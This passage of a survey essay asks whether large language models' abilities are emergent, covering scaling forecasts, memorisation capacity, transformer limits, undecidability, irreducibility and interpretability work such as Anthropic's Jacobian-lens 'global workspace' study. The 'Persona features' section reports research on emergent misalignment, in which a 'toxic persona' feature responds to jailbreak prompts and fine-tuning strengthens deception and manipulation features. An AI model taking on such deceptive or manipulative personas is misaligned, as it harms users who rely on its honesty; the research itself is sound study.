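Small models best predict quantities that average over many skills or tasks. Suppose models can have 1,000 skills, each of which appears suddenly, at scales spread evenly (on a logarithmic axis) from 10^18 to 10^26 operations. Every tenfold increase in computation then adds 125 skills, so the total rises in a straight line on that axis, and a forecaster can predict it accurately without knowing which 125 come next. Consistent with this, the study that first measured the 46 tasks found that average error over a set of tasks was predictable from the loss, but performance on individual tasks was difficult to predict.

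Averaging smooths out sudden changes only if they don't happen together. If many skills depended on one shared component, as in the invented language of Lubana and colleagues, they would improve together and the average would jump too. Averaging also doesn't ensure accurate forecasts when the data changes, since K2-Horizon's forecasts for the average of 13 benchmarks reversed the measured order.

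Small models help predict a particular behaviour in large models mainly when they already show measurable signs of it, such as occasionally writing a correct program or answering correctly after a hint. If they show no signs of it, or if the trend later reverses, even an accurate forecast of the loss gives little indication of when the behaviour will appear.

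## Could a large model's behaviour be impossible to capture in anything smaller?

Capturing a large model's behaviour in something smaller can mean building a smaller system that performs it, or finding a shorter account that explains or predicts it. A scaling law, for example, can forecast a large model's loss but can't answer a question or write a program. Even if no smaller system can perform a behaviour, there may still be a short explanation of it. A telephone directory with a million random numbers has to be long, but one sentence explains how to use it. Conversely, the only way to find out what some tiny systems will do is to run them.

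Failed experiments can't rule out a smaller performer, but mathematical arguments sometimes can.

### How many facts fit in a network?

The simplest argument comes from counting bits. One bit can distinguish two possibilities, so 40 bits can distinguish about a trillion. Suppose a network has to store a million facts of 40 bits each, none of which can be worked out from the others. There are then 2^40,000,000 possible lists of facts. A network of a given design with P parameters, each a 16-bit number, has at most 2^(16P) possible settings, and different lists need different settings. So P has to be at least 40,000,000/16, or 2.5 million. This minimum holds for every possible training method.

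Ordinary training does not get close to this limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised part of a string gives its tokens higher probabilities, and a compression program can use those probabilities to store the string in fewer bits. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total number of bits saved grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

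At that rate, the million facts need 40,000,000/3.6, or about 11 million parameters. A network with 5 million would store less than half of them after ordinary training, but the counting argument doesn't rule out a better method that could store them all. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best parameters. So the figure of 11 million supports the appearance reading, but only the figure of 2.5 million supports the reproduction reading.

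The measured constant also depends on how one trains and tests the model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies instead of random strings. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but by a factor of only 2 if a special token marked the useful text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Based on these constants, storing a million facts requires anywhere from 11 million to more than 50 million parameters.

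The counting argument covers only facts that a model can't work out from other facts. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the first five at random, which comes to about 47 bits per person based on the numbers of options they list. The city of work was always the city of the employer's headquarters, so a model that has learned where 263 employers are based can supply it for any number of people without storing anything more.

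A very short theory can predict how much a model stores without listing any of it. Models like those of Morris and colleagues hold roughly 3.6 random bits per parameter. They also fitted a formula with three constants to predict how well an outsider can tell, from a model's loss on a text, whether the text was in its training data. The formula uses only the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sizes of dataset, it predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95, where guessing scores 50, and the actual scores were 54.6, 71.1 and 95.9. It was less accurate for a model with 125 million parameters, where the score on the middle dataset was 65.7 instead of the predicted 75. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relation between size and storage in reverse, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts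 they can recall.

An account that predicted every individual answer, however, would have to be as long as the list of facts, because anyone who had it could answer the questions from it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reports a general theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The limit on performers therefore also applies to explanations if they have to be right every time. Explanations in science rarely have to meet that standard, and the theorem, as reported, leaves room for a short account that fails on very few inputs or predicts only averages. It also applies equally to small and large models. The paper also argues that the valuable part of a model is exactly the part that nobody can explain. The biographies are a counterexample to any simple version of this claim, since a store of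 facts can be valuable and incompressible without being mysterious.

### What can't a shallow transformer compute?

Some limits concern the steps of a computation rather than the amount of storage. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. A prompt names the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n mothers (out of n possible professions), and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably if

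H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights), d is the number of dimensions per head, and p is the number of bits of precision.

The proof involves three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace sends the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so her message has to let Xavier look up any of them. There are n^n possible lists of professions, so she needs n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two lists lead to the same message, and Xavier will get some question wrong for one of them.

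An attention layer is limited in the same way. Each head's output at the final token is a weighted average of values from all the tokens, which is one sum divided by another. The tokens in Faye's list contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator, so all the heads together receive only H(d + 1)p bits from her. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit precision, that is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, which is not enough for more than about 1,200 people. With 2,000 people, the theorem implies that the layer will get at least 14% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. Real layers may fail with fewer people because, as Peng and colleagues point out, their proof lets Grace encode her message in any way she likes, whereas attention can only send weighted sums.

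A second layer gets around this obstacle, because the first can find the mother and the second her profession. The proof therefore doesn't apply to models with dozens of layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to longer chains of functions. They considered decoders, the type of transformer behind most language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. The prompt gives the functions in reverse order of use, so the tokens that describe the last function can't take account of which of its values will matter. A decoder with L layers fails at a chain of L functions if

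H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a very small decoder succeeds. This was the first such proof for several layers that did not rely on an unproven conjecture.

The separation is exact, but it doesn't apply at practical sizes. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, and with the same 12 heads H·d·p is 12,288, so the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts longer than about 10^1,047 tokens. Two-layer models may well fail on much shorter prompts, but showing this would take a different proof or an experiment.

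Peng and colleagues also have an argument that covers transformers with any fixed number of layers. A computer can carry out a transformer's calculation on a prompt of N tokens with working memory that grows only as log N. Computer scientists widely believe that some simple-looking problems, such as determining whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal, need more memory than this. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve these problems for prompts of every length. But this limit applies to frontier models too, so it doesn't show that large models can do anything small ones can't.

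All these limits change if the model can write out intermediate steps. A model that first writes "John's mother is Helen" can read that sentence back and look up Helen's profession. Chen and colleagues show that, with L written steps, a single small layer can handle a chain of L functions. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, roughly any reasonably efficient one, if it can write enough steps. These steps make the answer longer. For long chains, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)), where n is again the number of entries in each list. A small model can therefore make up for having fewer layers by writing more steps, so anyone who claims that a task needs a large model has to specify how much the model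 may write before it answers.

None of this makes composition hard to explain. "Find the mother, then find her profession" fully describes the task and is as short for a million people as for ten. The retrieval task mentioned earlier, which needs a minimum number of layers, is also easy to state.

### Undecidable properties of an infinite magnet

The arguments so far limit what small systems can do. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) tried to prove something closer to Anderson's original claim, that some large-scale properties can't in general be derived from the laws governing the parts. They made the Ising model's grid of spins carry out computations.

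Their construction starts with a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells whose colours all update together by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some automata are universal, meaning they can run any computer program encoded in the starting row.

Gu and colleagues then designed small blocks of spins that act as logic gates. If a magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge of a block, its lowest-energy arrangement has the correct output along the opposite edge. Identical groups of these blocks cover the plane, and each row of groups computes the automaton's next step from the row before. A magnetic field on the first row of spins supplies the program. The lattice's ground state, its lowest-energy arrangement, then contains the complete history of the computation.

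No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and none can always determine what share of a universal automaton's cells will be black in the long run. To connect this to magnetism, the researchers added "magnifier" blocks, in which all the spins point one way if a certain cell is black and the other way if it is white. If these blocks are large enough, they account for most of the lattice's magnetisation, and the share of black cells can be calculated from it. A general method for deriving magnetisation from the interactions between spins would solve an unsolvable problem, so no such method exists. There is also no general method for deriving the correlation length and several other standard quantities.

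The theorem is about methods that work for every lattice of this kind. It does not rule out solving many particular lattices, including the ordinary magnet. It also covers only ground states, although Gu and colleagues expect a similar result at higher temperatures.

The more important restriction is that the lattice has to be infinite. Anyone can in principle find the ground state of a finite lattice by checking every arrangement. Gu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that physicists also need infinite systems to make sense of phase transitions, which still help them understand real matter. But the comparison is weak, because physicists can estimate how large a magnet must be before its difference from an infinite one stops mattering. No general method can provide such an estimate for these lattices. If one could, anyone could learn the infinite lattice's magnetisation by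 calculating that of a large enough finite lattice. For example, a program might run for 10^30 steps before it starts filling the grid with black cells. Every lattice that anyone could simulate would then have a magnetisation quite different from the infinite lattice's.

On finite lattices, the difficulty becomes how long the computation takes. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) links the undecidable properties to NP-complete problems on finite lattices, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

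A neural network is finite in every relevant way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. That is far too many to try, but a computer could compute the response to any of them by running the model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the same point about a network's internal states. N states have 2^N possible properties, and every property has a description, though it may be too long for any scientist to use.

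Theorists have designed idealised networks that are universal, but one classic design stores unlimited memory in the digits of a single number. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements this design, and the single-layer version becomes unreliable after retrieving about eight items, even with 64-bit numbers. A real model could instead get unlimited memory by writing to and reading from an external store. Some questions about what it would eventually do might then be undecidable. But the same is true of a universal automaton whose rule fits into eight bits, so this kind of unpredictability does not require a large network.

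### Processes without a shortcut

Even a finite process may be what Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to go through its steps. A cellular automaton in which every cell copies its left neighbour is reducible, because anyone can predict the row after a million steps by shifting the starting pattern a million places.

An irreducible process can still have a short description. An automaton's rule, starting row and number of steps may all fit on one line and together determine the result exactly, but they give no faster way to compute it than running the automaton. A directory of random numbers has a long description, but you can look up any entry quickly.

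In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies the idea to learning. He replaced neural networks with "rule arrays", grids in which each position uses one of two simple automaton rules. In one experiment, the goal was for the pattern grown from a single black cell to survive for exactly 50 steps. He reached it by changing the rule at one random position at a time and keeping every change that didn't make the result worse. In another experiment, an array learned to approximate a simple mathematical function after 50,000 such changes. Other versions compressed data or continued a sequence.

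Successful arrays differed from run to run, and most looked complicated. Wolfram thinks they merely "happen to work", because training picks out whatever complex behaviour fits the goal. He concludes that one can't expect a general explanation of how a trained system does what it does, and that such systems would lose much of their power if they were forced to be understandable.

Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that learning doesn't need a large system, or even a conventional neural network, but much weaker evidence that the results have no explanation. He infers irreducibility largely from how the arrays look and from his experience with similar systems, and he doesn't prove it for any of the arrays. He also found that he could reach some lifetimes by placing the second rule at a single well-chosen position, so the task has a simple solution in those cases, although random changes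 don't usually find it. When he used ordinary engineering methods to design an array that computes a particular logical function, he could follow how it worked, but it was considerably larger than the arrays found by random changes.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) discusses nearly the opposite conjecture, proposed by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of certain intelligent systems. Nobody has proved this one either, and the paper's formal results don't depend on it.

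Even if Wolfram is right, his argument gives little support to the idea that large models are special. His arrays are far smaller than any language model, so small systems would already lack an explanation.

The main reply to irreducibility is that scientists seldom need to predict every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained simple automata and found that some irreducible ones become predictable. *Prediction* (2010) notes that coarse-graining works even for rule 110, a universal automaton, and compares this with the air in an office. Nobody can predict the path of any of the air's roughly 10^25 molecules beyond a few collisions, but physics still works well because physicists seek only approximate answers.

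Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's first arrays, gives an example we can check by hand. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns are disordered. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells, look at it only every third step, and call a block black if all three of its cells are black. Three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, which must have come from seven, and those from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbouring blocks were black before. This lets us predict, without simulating the individual cells, that a run of 101 black blocks will shrink to 99, then 97, and disappear on the 51st look.

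The example also shows what coarse-graining can leave out. Tracking solid black blocks gives no information about the rest of the pattern, which contains all the complexity. Wolfram makes a similar point about large networks. He accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and that the smooth training curves of large networks are among them, but he doubts that such regularities will reveal how a network processes information.

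Useful coarse properties are not guaranteed to be predictable. Gu and colleagues constructed lattices in which magnetisation, a standard example of a coarse quantity, is undecidable. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* examines whether undecidable systems can have decidable coarse-grained models. The answer can depend on both the system and the quantity, so neither irreducibility nor the success of physics settles the question for neural networks.

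### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence, using "emergence" to mean new behaviour of a whole rather than sudden onset with scale. According to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, early theorists such as C. D. Broad held the strong view, that emergent properties are objective features of the world with their own causal powers. Weak emergence is usually a claim about what people can know or derive. Bedau calls it "innocent" in *Weak Emergence* (1997) and counts connectionist modelling, the study of neural networks, among the fields where it is commonplace. On his account, a weakly emergent property follows from the facts about a system's parts, but one can derive it only by simulation.

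Strong emergence is implausible for neural networks. A network computes its output by arithmetic on its parameters, its input and sometimes random numbers. If its developers copy all of these to another computer that does the same arithmetic, they get the same output. A copy of a frontier model therefore has the same surprising abilities as the original. Strong emergence would require a property that this arithmetic doesn't determine, and none of the phenomena first seen in large models gives any reason to believe that such a property exists.

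Weak emergence is much more plausible. Nobody can generally work out what a network will learn without training it, or how it will answer an unfamiliar question without running it. But this is true of a network with a million parameters as well as one with a trillion. Some quantities are also easier to predict than others. Developers have forecast the loss of large models from smaller ones. These forecasts aren't derived from the large model's parameters, but they show that running the model isn't the only way to learn its loss.

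Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that Bedau's definition is too broad. A program that produces disordered static may also be impossible to predict without running it, but the static has no large-scale pattern to call emergent. She therefore also requires the system's large-scale states to be compressible. Gliders in the Game of Life, an automaton on a grid, illustrate both conditions. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. It may be necessary to run the automaton to find out whether a starting pattern will produce gliders, but a single short rule describes a glider's motion as long as nothing gets in its way.

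Bedau's definition allows that a large network's behaviour could be weakly emergent even if nobody could ever find a pattern in it. Berenstain's definition also requires the behaviour to have a short description at a larger scale than the individual parameters.

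## Do large models need their own level of description?

Krakauer and colleagues set roughly the same standard for language models as Berenstain sets for automata. A jump in test scores is not enough without a coarse-grained description that can make predictions. They list five conditions and accept the word "emergence", meaning a new level of description, when at least some of those conditions hold.

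| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same general kind leads to a new internal organisation with a short description |
| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly at some value of a control variable, and the new one needs a new description |
| Compression | The system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently |
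| Novel bases | The system develops a small internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities |
| Generalization | What the system acquires for one task helps it with different ones |

These conditions lead them to discount double descent itself, the well-known pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, because linear regression can show it too. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In a convolutional network, the peak in the error coincided with a switch in the spectrum of the learned weights from an exponential to a power law. This suggests that the network had reorganised how it encodes its inputs.

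The best-known example of compression that Krakauer and colleagues give is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations came to represent the state of the board, although it had never been shown a board, and this did not involve an increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues add that a later study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and that there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

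They judge the evidence from language models to be provocative but incomplete, whether it consists of sudden jumps, abilities that nobody trained for or internal models of the world. They also argue that even a confirmed new ability would not amount to emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many problems with few ideas. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* turns their criterion into three tests: whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the weights add nothing to the prediction once the circuit is known. According to the survey, most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have not been tested this way.

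### Does training defeat the comparison with matter?

Anderson's argument may not apply to networks. In a magnet, structure comes from many similar parts following simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They use "knowledge-in" for organisms, economies and language models, which take in structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight individually, so little of a network's structure arises on its own. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training "programs" it into a network.

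Part of this objection is about terminology. Developers train models to predict text, while nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure, but that difference doesn't determine whether a short description of the behaviour works. Krakauer and colleagues accept that engineered systems also have to screen off irrelevant microscopic details.

The more serious worry is that parts with individually adjusted values may not average out. Hopfield's memory network is a useful test, and Krakauer and colleagues include this kind of memory among their examples of knowledge-in emergence. Each of its N² connections has its own value, which depends on the stored patterns. Let s_i be the current value of neuron i, and define the network's overlap with pattern μ as

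m_μ = (ξ_1^μ s_1 + ξ_2^μ s_2 + … + ξ_N^μ s_N) / N.

The overlap is 1 if the network is exactly in that pattern and close to 0 if its state is unrelated to it. Substituting the storage rule into the total signal that neuron i receives gives

Σ_j w_ij s_j = ξ_i^1 m_1 + ξ_i^2 m_2 + … + ξ_i^P m_P.

For a million neurons and ten patterns, ten overlaps replace 10^12 weights. To predict the overlaps after all the neurons update together, a theorist also needs to know how many neurons have each combination of values across the ten patterns. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, and if the patterns are random, each belongs to roughly 1,000 neurons. The theorist can therefore predict later overlaps from the current ten without using the individual weights.

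So individually set weights don't rule out a coarse-grained theory. But the frequencies of the combinations are properties of the stored patterns, so after training the difficulty lies in the structure of the data rather than in the weights.

Simon and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that very different datasets share statistical properties. For example, many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law in many languages. They also cite an experiment in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, apparently because the data mattered more than the architecture. If this is typical, they suggest, people who study networks may really be studying the structure of data.

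Krakauer and colleagues draw a less hopeful conclusion from a similar premise. They think the case for emergence is weaker the more information about the world language already contains, because a network could copy the regularities one by one without forming a coarse-grained model of them. The same network can do both. A model learning the invented biographies, for example, had to store each birth date but could infer the city of work from the employer.

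The comparison with matter therefore holds only in a weaker form. Magnets made of many different materials have the same critical exponents, but the laws of a trained network would probably hold only for a certain kind of data.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues propose studying deep learning at three levels, which they call physics, biology and psychology. The physics would be a mathematical theory of training and its aggregate results, such as the loss. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect to need all three, with the biology connecting the other two.

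The biology is still largely qualitative, and Simon and colleagues list its assumptions: that meaningful features correspond to directions in activation space, that mechanisms occupy particular parts of the network, that only a few are active on any input, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. They hope a theory of training will show when these assumptions hold.

They compare their scheme with one by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, how it computes it and how the computation is physically carried out. For addition, the top level specifies that 27 and 15 make 42. The middle level specifies a procedure, such as carrying digits from column to column or counting up from 27. The bottom level consists of the transistors or nerve cells that carry out the procedure.

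The match is loose, and Simon and colleagues claim only a rough analogy. Marr's three levels all describe the same computation, but much of the physics in Simon and colleagues' scheme concerns how training produces a network, which is closer to development than to physical implementation. A personality isn't a single computation either. Neither scheme depends on size. A pocket calculator has all three of Marr's levels, and researchers can study the training, circuits and behaviour of a network with a million parameters. Anderson's levels are different because new ones appear as systems get larger. A useful psychology for frontier models would support his argument only if small models lacked one.

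### Can a higher level have more causal power?

Some researchers have tried to measure whether a coarse description captures causes better than a detailed one, an idea called causal emergence. One measure is effective information. Imagine that someone sets a system to one of its states, choosing each with equal probability, and that an observer sees only the state that comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state reveals about the choice:

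EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the choice),

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and from D it always stays at D. If the starting state is chosen uniformly at random, all four states are equally likely to come next, so the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, if the system starts in A, B or C, and zero if it starts in D. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is about 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

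If we merge A, B and C into a single state, M, the system always goes from M to M and from D to D, so we can tell from the next state exactly which state was chosen. With two equally likely choices, that is 1 bit of information. The coarse description seems to capture more causation than the detailed one.

The difference comes entirely from how often each state is chosen. Choosing equally between M and D selects D half the time, while choosing equally among the four states selects it a quarter of the time. If someone chooses D half the time in the four-state version, and A, B and C one-sixth of the time each, the two terms become about 1.79 and 0.79 bits, and the result is 1 bit. Choosing M three-quarters of the time in the two-state version gives 0.81 bits. When the choices are the same at both levels, this system's two levels give the same figure, and merging states cannot raise the figure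 in any system.

Merging still shortens the description, since two states now predict as well as four did, but it doesn't add causal power. The measure also shows why any claim about a network's higher-level variables has to specify the interventions. Setting all of a model's activations at random would mostly produce combinations that no text ever causes, so a score based on them would reveal little about how the model handles text.

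A more useful standard is whether researchers can predict a model's behavior from a higher-level variable, and change that behavior by changing the variable, without working through the model's weights. They may need the weights to find the variable, just as an engineer needs some physics to build a thermometer.

### Features and circuits

In interpretability research, a feature is a variable that a network represents in its activations, usually as a direction. A circuit is a set of connections through which later layers combine features into new ones. Features and circuits together form a causal graph, in which the nodes are features and the links are their influences on each other.

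Researchers can intervene at this level by turning a feature up or down and watching the output, but descriptions at this level can be long. The remark about overwhelmingly large causal graphs that Krakauer and colleagues quote comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and refers to graphs of linked features. These graphs can grow quickly, since 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs, any of which might be linked. A feature-level account of one answer may therefore be accurate and causal without being a useful coarse-graining.

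Researchers can also describe the same mechanism in more than one way. In a study of how a language model tracks its position in a line of text, they could describe the representation either as a family of separate features or as a single curve along which the position varies. The curve is a much shorter description, which suggests that some of the size of these graphs comes from the vocabulary used to describe the model and not from the model itself.

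Anthropic's remark concerns only its own models, so it doesn't establish that graphs get disproportionately larger as models grow. Some circuits are also simple enough to study theoretically. One example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Simon and colleagues report that the discovery of induction heads prompted theorists to study how they form.

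### Persona features

The features that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment come closer to a compact explanation. Researchers look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, examines the feature that was most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, it activated most strongly on those that tried to change the assistant's character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

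In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. In misaligned models, steering could return the rate of misaligned answers almost to its level before fine-tuning.

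This is strong evidence on intervention, because changing one number can move the behaviour in either direction. The evidence on prediction is weaker. The 62% is the highest rate that Vetter and colleagues obtained, and a persona feature can suggest that an answer will be harmful but gives little idea of what it will say. Forecasting the effect of a new fine-tuning dataset also requires knowing how strongly that dataset activates the feature.

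Persona features belong partly to the biology of a model and partly to its psychology, because researchers find them in activations but describe them in terms of character. They also fit the idea that a network's higher-level variables come from its data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the features that had caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

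### A shared workspace

The most ambitious candidate comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a study at Anthropic. It looked for something in Claude with the same function as the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, and that a little information enters a shared workspace where many processes can read it.

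They began with the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. At each layer, a token has a list of activations, h. A small change to h affects the final layer at that token and at later ones, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions and 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. They then calculated

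scores = W · norm(J h),

where norm rescales the list and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. Each token has its own direction in the lens, and the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can reproduce is its J-space component.

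Only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at a time, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations, but they had a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. When prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction without changing the other activations, the answer became "6". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

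Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a direction outside the J-space would have worked just as well. They measured each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space component made up roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in the result. Swapping only that component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping only the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the J-space fixed. For these questions, the J-space therefore comes close to screening off the rest of the activations, which is the most demanding of the survey's three tests.

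The same variable also worked in different contexts. Replacing France with China could change a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. That is far more often than one would expect from changing an irrelevant direction, but a theory that predicts about half the answers correctly is still rough. Exchanges worked best with countries and poorly with number words.

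The J-space also leaves out much of the model's processing. When researchers replaced Spanish with French in the J-space while a model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly changed scores on tests of sentiment and multiple-choice knowledge. So the J-space is a candidate variable for flexible reasoning but not for the model as a whole.

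One experiment didn't use the lens to define its main measurement. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of the internal codes for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the blend fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. A variable that settles into one of a few values is easier to use in a short theory than one that can take any value.

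### How well does the workspace hold up?

Anthropic invited outside specialists to assess the work, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, see close parallels but also important differences. The brain's workspace relies on signals that circulate between regions, while a transformer passes activations through its layers in one direction. Human working memory also holds only three or four items, but they suspect that many of the 25 active directions are facets of the same idea. Anthropic's later analyses found about six coherent ideas in total.

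A useful level of description could exist even if the brain comparison is wrong. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in his commentary that he is convinced models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He considers the lens a rough approximation to the real variables. For example, it assigns one direction to each token, but a model that tokenizes 22 as two separate digits probably still has a direction for the number twenty-two.

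Nanda and two collaborators also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They reproduced several of the main results, although the division into layers was less clean. The experiments on rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

Nanda's results on two-step questions are harder to interpret. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might infer "France" and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities, without any intermediate step. Exchanging "France" for another country would change the answer in either case. In Claude, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which supports the two-step account.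 In Qwen, exchanging the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require an intermediate step.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) argue that the lens favours coherent features, meaning directions along which a small change persists or grows from layer to layer and has a similar effect in different contexts. An average of many Jacobians would favour these because effects that differ between contexts tend to cancel. They tested the theory on a toy transformer and on a Bayes filter, an exact formula for updating beliefs, both of which predicted the output of a simple random process. When they changed the process to make features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as the theory predicted. They take no position on whether coherence implies a global workspace, so a strong signal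 in the lens is not by itself evidence of one.

If the J-space is a genuine level of description, we might expect different systems to share it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, so concepts are arranged in roughly the same way in both once the axes are aligned. Its supplement extends the result to video models. This would be stronger agreement than the shared neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues found in ordinary activations. But the lens uses words to define its directions for both language and vision models, so some of the agreement could come from relations between the words.

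### Do these variables appear only in large models?

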